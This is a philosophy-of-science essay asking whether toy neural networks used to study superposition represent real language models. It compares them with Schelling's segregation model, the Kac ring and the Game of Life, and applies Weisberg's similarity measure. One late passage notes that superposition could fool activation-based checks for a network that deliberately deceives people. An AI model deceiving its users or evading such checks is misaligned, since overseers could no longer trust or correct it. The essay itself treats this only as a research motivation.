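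Outside the plateau, errors in the sparsity are more serious. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. Recovering a list of n numbers, of which at most k are non-zero, takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. If each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, then k is roughly pn, and the middle layer needs

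m ≥ c·n·p·log(1/p)

dimensions for some constant c. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the number of features per dimension:

n/m ≤ 1/(c·p·log(1/p))

Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this ceiling by a factor of 10 × (ln 100/ln 1000), or about 6.7. Elhage and colleagues warn that the connection between compressed sensing and the toy network is not entirely straightforward, and trained networks may stay well below the ceiling. Still, a researcher who gets the sparsity wrong by a factor of ten could be badly wrong about how many features the layer can represent.

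No single value of the sparsity S would describe a language model. Elhage and colleagues guess that some of the people represented in language models come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). In a layer that encodes these people alongside common grammatical features, the features' frequencies would differ by many orders of magnitude.

A toy network could still be target-directed. A researcher who had measured the features of one layer could train a toy network with matching parameters, use it to predict something about the layer, such as how much its features interfere, and check the prediction against the layer. In the 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues instead chose sparsities and importances to cover a range of cases, and took none of them from a trained language model.

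### Surrogates, which do have a particular target

Machine learning has simple models of particular networks. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) discusses short lists of rules and small decision trees that approximate an opaque machine-learning system so that people without technical training can understand how it works overall.

Suppose a bank uses a large network to decide on loan applications. An analyst could run thousands of applications through the network, record its decisions and fit a small decision tree to them. The network is the tree's target because the data came from it. The analyst can test the tree by counting the applications on which their decisions differ. If the bank retrains the network, the analyst has to fit a new tree.

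Páez describes these surrogates as models of models. In the natural and social sciences, a toy model and a detailed model usually share a target, such as a market or an animal population. A surrogate's target is the detailed model. Like surrogates, the toy superposition networks are small and direct attention to networks rather than to nature. But they were trained on data from a random number generator, so they would come out the same even if every weight in every language model were different. Researchers can still give them a target, as Schelling could have done with his chessboard, but they have to argue separately that the target resembles the toy networks.

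A surrogate captures only statistical links between a system's inputs and outputs, and Páez assumes that people can interpret the features it uses. The bank's decision tree might show that income matters more than age, but it would not show how the network encodes income. Questions of that sort led researchers to build the toy networks.

### General and generic use

Generalized modelling seems a better fit for networks that lack a particular target. In Weisberg's account, it has a *generalized target*, an abstraction made up of the features that many specific targets share. For example, kangaroos, Tasmanian devils and people all reproduce sexually, but sexual reproduction in general doesn't exist in the world, so a model of it targets the features common to all the specific cases.

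Elliott-Graves argues that this conflates two uses of a model. In *general* use, a model applies to many actual systems, and researchers want to learn about each of them. In *generic* use, it concerns a non-specific system and need not apply to anything real. She compares generic use to asking for cola without caring about the brand.

Her example of general use is the equation for logistic growth:

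dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of a population, r is its maximum growth rate and K is the largest size its environment can support. A small population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The equation's early proponents meant it to cover many populations, and in 1927 Reed and Pearl published curves for laboratory fruit flies and for the people of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut. Each population has its own values of r and K.

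Schelling's segregation model is her example of generic use. He made it up to show his students, starting with a row of x's and 0's on paper. Extending it to two dimensions required a more specific rule for where people could go, so he used a checkerboard with some squares left blank. He considered hexagons but decided squares were good enough. He didn't base the model on a particular city or intend it to represent one. Its main value is as a *how-possibly explanation*, which describes a way something could come about. It shows that mild preferences can be enough for segregation, which is worth knowing whether or not any city became segregated that way.

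Elliott-Graves thinks the idea of a generalized target helps with neither use. When ecologists apply the logistic equation to flies, marmots and people, they are studying all these populations, and "the generalized target" is at best shorthand for the list. Schelling's target was non-specific from the start, and he never collected segregated cities to work out what they had in common. Elliott-Graves gives his target the same status as the target of a hypothetical model. On her view, Weisberg's second kind of modelling includes two kinds, one of which is close to his third. Weisberg's later essay "Modeling" allows for this split, because it lists "a cluster of targets" and "a generalized target" as separate options.

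In earlier work, John Matthewson and Weisberg drew a related distinction between a model's *actual generality*, which depends on how many actual systems it applies to, and its *possible generality*, which depends on how many logically possible systems it applies to. The logistic equation has a lot of both, since it also covers species that are extinct or have yet to evolve. Schelling's model has high possible generality, because segregation appears under many different preferences, neighbourhood sizes and rules of movement. Elliott-Graves denies that this is what makes the model generic. She argues that even if segregation appeared under only a few rules, we would still have learned something from the model about how individual behaviour can affect a whole city.

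She also points out that leaving an equation's parameters, r and K, without values extends it only to merely possible populations. It is therefore a mistake, though a natural one, to call it more general than one with the numbers filled in. To learn about an actual population, someone has to supply its r and K.

### Which use fits the toy networks

The toy networks look more like Schelling's chessboard than like Reed and Pearl's curves. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance and had no measured sparsities from actual networks, so their maps of when superposition occurs cover possible networks. They also built the ReLU output network to find out whether a network *could* encode more features than it has dimensions, which is a how-possibly question. Their casual choice of a uniform distribution also resembles Schelling's choice of squares.

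But Elhage and colleagues had a different aim from Schelling's. They wanted to understand neurons in larger networks, and they tested the toy networks against actual ones, as researchers do in general use. Two of their comparisons concern more than whether certain kinds of neuron exist. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. Later layers detect more complex things, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and complex things are rarer, so one would expect more polysemantic neurons there, based on the toy networks. In transformer language models, neurons in the first layer that has them are often extremely polysemantic. Perhaps these neurons tell apart different readings of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and any one reading is very rare.

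Both comparisons avoid the problem of unknown parameters because they assume only that one layer's features are sparser than another's, or that they are very sparse. They can therefore support a modest general use without the measurements that a target-directed use would need. Their weakness is that Elhage and colleagues inferred the sparsities from what the layers seem to do. In one case they expected sparser features in late layers, and in the other they had a reason to expect very sparse features at the start of the network. Both explanations are plausible, but with this much freedom in assigning sparsities, the toy networks could have accommodated quite different observations.

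Elliott-Graves insists that models are general or generic only in use, so the toy networks need not be only one or the other. Their use to show that superposition can occur is generic and requires no facts about language models. The claim that neurons become more polysemantic as features become sparser is an attempt at general use, with InceptionV1 and transformers as its first two targets. The pentagons and tetrahedra have no such targets in the 2022 paper, so their use is generic at most so far.

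### Overgeneralizing

Models for general use face a trade-off between applying widely and applying well, because a model that covers many systems has to leave out what is peculiar to each. In ecology those peculiarities often matter. Unlimited exponential growth applies in a sense to every population, since all of them would grow that way if nothing held them back, but it applies well only to bacteria in a laboratory, and only for a while. Elliott-Graves thinks the idea of a generalized target hides this trade-off. Once a modeller has removed every peculiarity, all the local targets look identical to the generalized one, and the modeller can easily expect the model to fit them all equally well.

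If the target is neural networks in general, the omitted details could matter a great deal. Elhage and colleagues give an example, although they don't present it as a limit on their toy networks. A toy network is limited by its fixed number of dimensions, whereas a large network may be limited by computation instead. *Mixture-of-experts* networks, a design common among large language models, divide their neurons into blocks and use only some blocks on each input, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In the extreme case, in which only active neurons require computation, one could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without adding any computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts networks.

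Whether this kind of generalizing is safe depends on how alike the members of the class are. Elliott-Graves discusses the Ising model, which physicists developed to study how magnets lose their magnetism when heated. It also works as an abstract account of sudden transitions, and physicists have applied it to many actual systems, including boiling water. She attributes this success to homogeneity, meaning that even complicated physical systems can share the causes that matter. When some physicists extended the Ising model to segregation in cities, the result was interesting as an exploration of concepts, but she sees no reason to expect it to predict what happens in any city.

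Neural networks might be more like magnets than like cities. They consist of the same few operations, and researchers train them in similar ways. Elhage and colleagues cite evidence that neurons in different networks respond to the same properties. But networks differ in architecture, activation function and training data, and the results of toy experiments depend on some of these differences. The analogy with magnets would be more convincing if somebody had shown that these differences stop mattering in larger networks.

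### From how possibly to how actually

The second danger is using a generic model to explain a particular case. Weisberg compares a map of Philadelphia from the 2010 census with the output of Schelling's model. In both, 75% of neighbours are of the same race, and he calls this an example of target-directed modelling. Elliott-Graves replies that the match in outcome does not establish the cause. Segregation has other well-known causes, including deliberate government policies such as redlining, the practice of marking Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. Schelling's mechanism might have caused the segregation in Philadelphia, contributed to it or played no part, and finding out requires evidence about Philadelphia. Koch goes further, holding that the model's extreme simplifications will never have anything in common with the complexity of a real city.

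Elliott-Graves's more cautious objection seems the better one, and it applies easily here. Polysemantic neurons occur in both language models and toy networks. Superposition produces them in the toy networks, but this doesn't show that it produces them in language models, since a layer without superposition can have polysemantic neurons too. The 2022 comparisons with real networks mostly concern the outcome, namely the kinds of neuron and how common they are, so they are in the same position as the two maps of Philadelphia. To support superposition as the mechanism, researchers would need evidence that the layer in question encodes more features than it has dimensions.

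Elhage and colleagues are more careful about this in some places than in others. They write that their demonstration suggests superposition "may also occur in practice", which is a how-possibly claim. They later added a sentence about explaining why neurons respond to one feature or to many, and it reads as a claim about how things actually are. Elliott-Graves notes that the word "general" makes it easier to move from the first kind of claim to the second, because it suggests that a model already applies to real systems when it may apply only to possible ones.

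Reasoning from real systems to hypothetical ones is less risky than the reverse. Once researchers know that a mechanism operates in many real systems, they can safely explore what it would do in systems that don't exist. If interpretability researchers had first established superposition in a dozen language models and then built toy networks to explore its limits, the question of what those networks represent would be much less pressing.

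### Replications and variants

Because the toy networks are easy to train, other researchers have repeated and altered the experiments, and several described their results in comments published with the paper. Some made no important changes. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of features at fractional dimensionalities and the sudden jumps during training. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, repeated the basic experiments and those with a ReLU in the hidden layer, with identical findings. Elhage and colleagues replied to Wu and Mossing that some of the findings had surprised them, and that the replication made a quirk or bug in their own code less likely. This support is important, but it concerns the same equations and synthetic data.

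Elhage and colleagues also tested a larger case, with three features and two dimensions instead of two features and one dimension, which gives the network more options. It can drop the third feature or one of the others, pair the third with one of the others, or pair the first two and give the third its own dimension. The resulting map again has regions with sharp borders, so the phase changes are not limited to the smallest case.

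Changing the activation function made more of a difference. Sachan, at Redwood, found that the maps look quite different with other activation functions, which suggested to him that some functions produce more polysemantic neurons than others. The researchers at Redwood then studied a slightly different toy network, treating superposition as a problem of dividing a limited capacity among features, and analysed the role of the activation function further. Many language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, so the borders on the 2022 maps may not hold for them even approximately.

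McGrath's extra solution, in which two features share one direction, appears when features are common and both are important. He also found settings at which the loss has two separate minima. Near a transition, the better minimum can have a much smaller *basin of attraction*, so training reaches it from far fewer starting points. A trained network may therefore end up in the worse one, and a map of trained networks can differ from a map of the best possible weights even for the same equation. McGrath suggested that hops between such minima could also explain the sudden jumps during training in larger toy networks, if the pattern extends to them.

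Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer fed their toy networks a compressed version of the sparse features and also tried an architecture with enough neurons to avoid polysemantic ones altogether. They found a way of initializing and training the networks that gave each neuron a single feature, and concluded that, at least in some limits, this may not reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues had removed superposition from their own toy networks by penalizing large activations, which raised the loss, and they expected a large drop in performance for real networks with a fixed number of neurons. The two conclusions are compatible because only the first concerns networks with spare neurons. But someone who wants to know how much avoiding polysemantic neurons would reduce a language model's performance gets a different answer depending on which toy network they consult.

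A fairly modest result holds across all these changes. Small networks with a suitable nonlinearity, trained on sparse features that outnumber their dimensions, often go into superposition, and they do so more as the features become sparser. The exact borders, the set of solutions and the disadvantage of avoiding polysemantic neurons depend on the details. In Matthewson and Weisberg's terms, the agreement among these models is evidence of possible generality, and a researcher could add many more toy networks without learning how many language models the result applies to.

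Even agreement between models can mislead. Elliott-Graves cites a study of Schelling's model by Ryan Muldoon, Tony Smith and Weisberg, in which segregation emerged even when the agents preferred neighbours unlike themselves. A result that appears whatever the agents prefer may come from something built into the set-up. The toy networks also share much of their set-up, since in almost all of them the experimenter decides what the features are, makes them sparse and trains the network to reproduce every feature.

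The set-up doesn't force superposition on every network, which partly answers this worry. Superposition disappears when the ReLU is missing or when the features are always active. But these comparisons don't test the assumptions that the networks share. A test of whether those assumptions matter would have to include networks trained to predict text.

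## Models of a merely possible network, or of nothing

Weisberg's other two kinds of modelling, hypothetical and targetless, don't require the toy networks to represent anything that exists. The 2022 paper gives some support to both readings. Elhage and colleagues repeatedly refer to a larger network that nobody has trained, and they discuss at length geometry that may have no counterpart outside the toy networks.

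### Targets that don't exist

Weisberg's examples of hypothetical modelling include populations with more than two sexes, which no law of physics rules out, and perpetual motion machines, which would break the laws of thermodynamics. Weisberg thinks we can still learn from a model of an impossible thing why that thing doesn't exist, and which laws would have to be different if it did.

It is less clear what such a model is a model of. *Representing Non-actual Targets?* (Verreault-Julien 2022) quotes Weisberg as saying that the targets are "nothing at all" or, with a little more nuance, possibilities. Weisberg adds that explaining how a model can inform us about possibilities would take a long discussion of metaphysics, which he does not give.

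Several accounts of representation, including one by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, require a model to denote its target, roughly as a name denotes a person. A model with no target can't meet this requirement. If the target is a merely possible network, the model may have something to denote, but Verreault-Julien doubts that anyone could observe that network or check how closely the model resembles it. It is then hard to say what would make a claim about the network true.

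### The imagined larger network

One could argue as follows that the toy network is a hypothetical model:

1. The input x stands for the activations of a larger, disentangled network, which has a neuron for each feature.
2. As far as anyone knows, no such network exists.
3. A model is about whatever its parts stand for.
4. So the toy network is about a system that doesn't exist.

Premise 1 is a fair reading of the way Elhage and colleagues introduce their first experiments, although it is not the only one.

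Premise 2 needs a qualification, because tiny disentangled networks do exist. In the absolute value network with three features and six neurons, for example, no neuron serves more than one feature. But nobody has a disentangled network with all the features of a language model. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a practical problem. They think most of the risk lies in getting a superposition-free network to perform well, rather than in making one. Even one that performed badly would be useful, since researchers could treat its neurons as the true features when studying ordinary networks. The imagined network is therefore more like the species with five sexes than the perpetual motion machine. It would be impossible only if the number of features were infinite.

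Premise 3 is the weakest. Only the input and output of the toy network stand for the imagined network. The middle layer stands for a smaller network of the kind researchers observe, and nearly all the findings concern how features fit into that layer. The experimenters also decide everything about the input x in advance, including the number of features, their sparsity and their importance, so they can't learn anything about the imagined network from the experiment.

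### What a model depicts and what it is about

Verreault-Julien has a more general reason to reject premise 3. He distinguishes a model's content, which is what it depicts, from its target, which is what people use it to reason about. The two often differ in fiction. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* depicts a farm ruled by talking pigs, but no one would deny that it has real targets, such as communism under Soviet rule.

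He argues that many supposedly hypothetical models work in the same way. His example of a perpetual motion machine is the ratchet and pawl, which the physicist Richard Feynman discussed in his lectures. A tiny wheel sits in a gas, and a ratchet is supposed to let it turn in only one direction, so that random knocks from the molecules would turn it forwards and do work. The machine fails because heat also shakes the pawl, which then sometimes lets the wheel slip back. Feynman used this machine to explain why there is a limit to the work anyone can get out of a real heat engine. Patent examiners draw on the same physics when they reject designs that inventors have submitted.

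Another of his cases is closer to the imagined network. In 1954 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that every economy satisfying certain assumptions has a competitive equilibrium. No actual economy satisfies them all, so the model seems to describe an economy that doesn't exist. Economists still use it as a benchmark, comparing actual markets with the ideal one to look for causes of inefficiency, such as sellers knowing more than buyers.

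The imagined larger network can serve as a benchmark because it encodes every feature without interference, so a smaller network's errors count as interference by comparison. The comparison is useful whether or not anyone ever builds the larger network, just as economists can use perfect competition as a benchmark whether or not a perfectly competitive economy exists. On this view, the imagined network is part of the toy network's content, and the target could be InceptionV1, a language model or some class of networks.

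The distinction between content and target allows for an actual target, but whether there is one depends on what researchers use the toy networks to reason about. Most of the 2022 paper's discussion section is about polysemantic neurons in networks that exist, so the target there is actual. Verreault-Julien admits that his approach sometimes requires abstract targets, such as restraint in animal combat in general rather than in any one species. He replies that every target leaves something out, so abstractness is a matter of degree. For the toy networks, the abstract target would be neural networks in general, which raises Elliott-Graves's worries about generalized targets again.

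In one part of the paper, the target does seem to be a network that doesn't exist. Elhage and colleagues use their results to ask whether somebody could build a competitive language model without superposition. Verreault-Julien argues that some models of unrealized possibilities still have an actual target. A model that depicts his unbroken coffee mug as broken is about that mug, because the mug is breakable now. Similarly, a model that depicts an existing language model after a change to its training could be about that language model. The argument works less well for a new architecture, which is more like a bridge that has been designed but not built. He doesn't claim that every model has an actual target, and a model of a new architecture could be one that doesn't.

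The philosopher Adam Toon (2010) treats models as props in games of make-believe, so a model can be representational without representing any actual object. For the toy network, the game would be to imagine that a list of random numbers is what a vast, perfectly tidy network produces when it processes a sentence. This accounts for the paper's description of x, but surrogative reasoning about language models would still require a connection between the game and language models.

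### Three claims about possibility

"Networks can use superposition" could mean at least three things:

- Some trained ReLU network *can* go into superposition.
- Language models *could* go into superposition.
- Language models *do* go into superposition.

The toy networks show by example that some trained ReLU networks can represent features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a formal test: an encoding is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. (The test has to exclude any features the network dropped, since a column of zeros also makes WᵀW non-invertible.) In the pentagon network, WᵀW is a five-by-five matrix built from two-dimensional vectors, so it can't be invertible. To apply the test to a language model, researchers would first have to find its features.

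A debate in physics shows how a single model can answer a question about what is possible. Two gases mix and never unmix, although the laws governing their molecules work equally well in reverse. Jebeile (2020), in *The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations*, recounts how the mathematician Mark Kac divided this puzzle into two questions. The broader question was whether reversible laws can be reconciled with irreversible behaviour. Kac held that any model with the required features settles this, and that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest had supplied one in 1907. In their model, numbered balls lie in two boxes, and at each step somebody draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other box. The narrower question was whether the two can be reconciled within classical mechanics, and for that Kac built a new model, which he considered closer in spirit to reality.

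The toy networks are a counterexample to the general claim that no layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann 2016) describes Schelling's model as similarly countering the belief that segregation must come from racism. But disproving the general claim about layers removes only one reason for thinking that language models can't represent features in superposition, and there might be other reasons specific to language models.

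Whether language models could use superposition depends on what "could" means. If it means that they have enough room, there is a strong mathematical argument that they could, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, for example, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) of only about 0.01. But room is not enough, since toy networks trained on dense data have just as much room and don't use superposition.

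If "could" means that training might lead there, the claim depends on what language models' features are like. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents superposition as something networks can do when features are sparse and some interference is tolerable. It suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This is a reasonable way to state the result for language models, as long as readers remember the conditions.

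"Could" can also mean only that, for all we know, language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues seem to mean this when they write that superposition "may also occur in practice". This version of the claim is the easiest to support, but it describes only what we know, and later evidence could overturn it without showing any mistake in the toy experiments.

The toy networks can't settle whether language models go into superposition, but researchers often assume that they do. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition "a widely accepted explanation" of polysemanticity and adopts it to simulate how polysemantic features arise. It also cites 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arises incidentally, from sparse regularization (a penalty that favours sparse activations) or from noise in the neurons. These causes don't depend on a shortage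 of dimensions.

### The Game of Life

On the targetless reading, the toy network has no target, not even the imaginary one that the hypothetical reading gives it. (Verreault-Julien points out that some philosophers also use "targetless" for models whose target turns out not to exist.) The standard comparison is Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In the course notes *Emergence*, Grobstein (2006) emphasizes that the outcomes are surprising even to someone who knows the rules, and that for some starting patterns the only way to find out what happens is to run them.

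Much of the 2022 paper reads like this kind of exploration. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network three dimensions and six features, divided into two groups of three. Features in the same group tended to occur together. Training went through distinct stages, visible in the loss curve, and each stage corresponded to a simple geometric transformation of the arrows. The arrows usually ended up forming an octahedron, with features from different groups at opposite corners. They report this as striking in its own right and don't compare it with the training of any particular large network.

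They also found an unexpected connection to physics. Suppose all features are equally important, the encoded ones have arrows of length 1, and there are no biases. If only one feature is active at a time, the part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Two arrows add nothing to this sum if they are at least 90 degrees apart, so training has to spread points out over a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem, which is to find the arrangement of electrons on a sphere that minimizes their repulsion. Several of the toy networks' shapes, including the square antiprism, are also solutions to the Thomson problem. Yet nobody concludes that the toy network models electrons. Researchers can learn from a structural resemblance without making what the model resembles its target.

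A system with no target can still show that something is possible. Grobstein notes that the Game of Life, with the right starting pattern, is a universal computer, which means it can carry out any computation a computer can. The Game of Life is therefore an example of how very simple local rules can be enough for universal computation, and it doesn't need to represent another system to show this. The toy networks likewise show that superposition is possible by being examples of it.

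The comparison has two limits. First, Elhage and colleagues designed the toy networks with real ones in mind. Second, the Game of Life sometimes has a target. Eason and colleagues list it among the classic examples of simulations that are more explanatory than predictive. A researcher might use it to explain how complicated patterns can arise from simple rules in nature. Whether it has a target then depends on its use, and the same is true of the pentagons.

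### Do toy models represent anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether toy models in general have targets. Luczak, in *Talk about toy models* (2017), holds that they can do important scientific work without representing anything, and distinguishes them from approximations and idealizations. His main example is the Kac ring.

The Kac ring has N sites with a black or white ball on each, and A of the sites are "active". At every step, all the balls move one site along, and any ball leaving an active site changes colour. Let δ be the number of white balls minus the number of black ones, divided by N. If being on an active site has nothing to do with a ball's colour, then

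δ(t + 1) = (1 − 2A/N) δ(t)

and the ring settles into an even mixture of black and white. The assumption corresponds to one that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann made about colliding molecules. With N = 25, A = 9 and only white balls at the start, the formula takes δ from 1 to 0.28 in one step and to about 0.08 in two. But after 25 steps every ball has passed all nine active sites and changed colour nine times, so the whole ring is black. After 50 steps it is white again. The formula can't hold for ever, and Kac concluded that Boltzmann's assumption needs a statistical reading, on which it describes average behaviour.

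Readers can follow this argument without asking which gas the ring represents. Luczak later wrote *Toys as tools for good science* (2023), which again separates toy models from representational ones and connects representation to the user's intentions. He and Lena Zuchowski also wrote about the Ehrenfests' toy models. According to a summary from Singapore Management University, they explain why these models could be important to scientists even though the models represent no real system.

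On Jebeile's reading, the Kac ring has a target, though a very general one. She agrees that the ring is far from realistic and consists entirely of idealizations, but argues that each idealization helps it represent general properties of irreversible behaviour. For example, the colour of the balls in the ring corresponds to the momentum of the molecules in a gas, which has to be reversed to run the gas backwards.

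Reutlinger and colleagues define a toy model as an extremely simple, highly idealized model that refers to a target phenomenon. Luczak can also call a system with no target a toy model, so the disagreement between them is partly about a word. We therefore can't infer from the phrase "toy model" in the 2022 title whether the networks have a target.

Reutlinger and colleagues distinguish *embedded* toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from *autonomous* ones, which don't. A model of the solar system with just the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, which we can use to add the missing planets and correct the orbit. Schelling's model is autonomous because there is no theory we can use to correct its results for income or incomplete knowledge of the neighbourhood. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded toy models can explain how things actually happen,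 under certain conditions, but that some autonomous ones, including Schelling's, explain only how things could happen.

The toy superposition networks seem to be autonomous. Researchers have plenty of mathematics about them, but no well-confirmed theory for correcting their results to account for everything a language model has that the toy networks lack. Making the networks more realistic could help, as it did in one of the cases Reutlinger and colleagues discuss. But they also warn that a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people may be realistic but is too complicated for anyone to grasp, and they think understanding requires grasping the model. A toy network with millions of realistic features would have the same drawback.

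Different parts of the 2022 paper fit the two views. Luczak's view fits the demonstration that superposition is possible, which refutes an intuition from linear networks much as the Kac ring exposes a problem in Boltzmann's assumption. It also fits most of the work on geometry and training. The view of Reutlinger and colleagues fits the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons. Their targets are phenomena that occur in particular places, such as segregation, and polysemanticity likewise occurs in particular networks. On this view, the toy networks with a ReLU in the middle layer give a possible explanation of polysemanticity.

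The paper's discussion of AI safety needs more than either view provides. Elhage and colleagues want to be confident that a network will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they think listing all of its features is a promising route. They warn that superposition makes such a list hard to produce. They also warn that superposition could mislead anyone who checks for deception by measuring how similar a network's activations are to known examples, because unrelated features can overlap. These warnings are about networks that people use, and how much weight the warnings deserve depends on whether those networks are in fact in superposition.

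## What similarity can and cannot settle

It seems sensible to study toy networks to learn about language models because the two are alike in some ways. On the simplest similarity account of representation, a model represents a target if and only if the two are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a well-known counterexample from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trace that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so the trace doesn't represent him, no matter how closely it resembles him.

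*How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) improves the similarity account by adding a user. It gives representation the form "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or group of scientists, X is the model, and W is an aspect of the real world. The scientist picks out properties of the model and claims that they resemble properties of the target to some degree. For example, James Watson used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA. He claimed that the two were alike in structure, not in material, and the model's angles only had to be close to the real bonding angles to support the double helix. Giere stresses that the scientist does the representing, not the similarity, since anything resembles anything else in countless respects.

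The purpose of a study affects which model is suitable. Scientists model water as a collection of molecules to study diffusion and as a continuous fluid to study its flow through pipes, and the two models don't conflict. Similarly, the ReLU output network and the absolute value network could both represent the same language model, the first for studying how it stores features and the second for studying how it computes with them.

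One claim of this form is that interpretability researchers use the ReLU output network to represent the residual stream of a certain language model, in order to understand why its features are hard to identify, and propose that both encode more features than they have dimensions. If what they propose is false, the toy network misrepresents that language model. Researchers could also make such a claim about a whole class of systems. Giere notes that one can test a claim about all mass-on-a-spring systems by measuring randomly selected ones. Researchers could similarly check randomly selected layers for superposition.

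Elhage and colleagues make it fairly clear who is using the toy networks and why, but their paper offers several candidates for W. One candidate, the imagined larger network, can't be W on this account because it isn't an aspect of the real world.

### Weisberg's measure

Giere's account doesn't include a way of measuring similarity. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg 2012) adapts one from psychology. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky 1977) had treated objects as collections of features and compared them by matching those features. Shared features make two objects more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. "Features" here means properties of the objects being compared, such as having a ReLU, rather than the features that a network encodes, so "traits" is a clearer word for them.

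The modeller first lists the traits that matter for the comparison, and then notes which of them the model has and which the target has. Weisberg divides the list into two kinds:

- *Attributes* are a system's states and the patterns they form. In Schelling's segregation model, they include the clusters of similar neighbours and the way small clusters grow into larger ones.
- *Mechanisms* are the rules that produce those states and patterns. In Schelling's model, they are the agents' preference for similar neighbours and the rule for moving.

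In a toy network, superposition is an attribute, and the ReLU and the training task are among the mechanisms that produce it.

Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, gives the full measure in a reply to critics:

S(m, t) = [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ)] / [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ) + αf(Mₐ−Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ−Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ−Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ−Mₘ)]

M stands for the model's traits and T for the target's, and the subscripts a and m mark attributes and mechanisms. M∩T contains the traits they share, M−T those that only the model has, and T−M those that only the target has. The function f measures how much a set of traits matters. By default it counts them, but the modeller can make a few special traits count for more than one. The six Greek letters are weights for the six groups. The score is 0 if model and target share nothing that carries weight, and 1 if they differ in nothing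 that carries weight.

The goal of the modelling determines the Greek letters. A modeller who wants a perfect copy gives all six groups the same weight. In how-possibly modelling, any plausible mechanism will do as long as it reproduces the target's attributes, so Weisberg keeps only two groups:

|Mₐ∩Tₐ| / (|Mₐ∩Tₐ| + |Mₐ−Tₐ|)

The vertical bars mean the number of traits in a set. This amounts to setting θ and α to 1 and the other weights to 0. Weisberg's book *Simulation and Similarity* also has a setting for modellers who care only about mechanisms, with ρ, β and δ at 1 and the rest at 0.

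### A toy network and a transformer layer

Suppose the model is the ReLU output network in its basic set-up, and the target is one layer of a transformer language model, together with the residual stream it reads from. The table lists some traits a researcher might compare. It assumes that the transformer layer is in superposition, which is the point in dispute. The last column is for the imagined disentangled network, a language model like the real one but large enough to have a neuron for every feature.

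| Trait | Kind | Toy network | Transformer layer | Imagined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | attribute | yes | yes | yes |
| Features in superposition | attribute | yes | yes (assumed) | no |
| A linear readout followed by a nonlinearity | mechanism | yes | yes | yes |
| Features that occur independently | attribute | yes | no | no |
| Training to return the input | mechanism | yes | no | no |
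| One table of weights for both encoding and readout | mechanism | yes | no | no |
| Features that tend to occur together | attribute | no | yes | yes |
| Some features thousands of times rarer than others | attribute | no | yes | yes |
| Training to predict text | mechanism | no | yes | yes |
| Features computed from the text | mechanism | no | yes | yes |
| Attention, which moves information between positions in the text | mechanism | no | yes | yes |
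| Other layers that add to the same stream | mechanism | no | yes | yes |
| A neuron for every feature | attribute | no | no | yes |

The toy network and the transformer layer share three traits. Three more belong only to the toy network and six only to the layer. With equal weights, the similarity is 3/(3 + 3 + 6) = 0.25. A researcher who doesn't mind what the toy network leaves out can set γ and δ, the weights on the layer's extra traits, to zero, which raises the similarity to 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5.

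The how-possibly setting gives an even higher score, 2/3, because two of the shared traits are attributes and only one attribute belongs to the toy network alone. If only mechanisms count, the score drops to 1/7, because the toy network and the layer share one mechanism, while two belong only to the toy network and four only to the layer.

These numbers are only illustrative. Splitting superposition into "more features than dimensions" and "directions not at right angles" would give 4/13 instead of 3/12. The difference in training task also appears twice in the list, once for each network, and removing either entry gives 3/11. Weisberg accepts that there is no context-independent rule for dividing a system into traits.

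The score also depends on the weighting function f. With equal weights, it would drop only from 3/12 to 2/12 if the layer turned out not to be in superposition. Researchers who built the toy networks to study superposition would presumably give it more weight than the other traits. If it counts five times as much as each of the others, the score is 7/16 when the layer has superposition and 2/16 when it doesn't. Weisberg hopes that background theory will settle such choices, but admits that it is often too weak to do so and that scientists can then reasonably disagree.

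The measure can at least help locate a disagreement. One researcher might call the toy network a good model of the layer and another might call it a poor one, even though they agree on every entry in the table. They may have different goals. The first may want to know whether training could produce such a layer, and the second how training actually produced this one.

### A different target, a different score

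The imagined network shares only two traits with the toy network: sparse features and the linear readout followed by a nonlinearity. Superposition now belongs only to the toy network, which has four traits of its own, and the imagined network has seven. All the scores change except the one for mechanisms:

| What counts | Weights set to 1 | Transformer layer | Imagined network |
|---|---|---|---|
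| Everything | all six | 3/12 | 2/13 |
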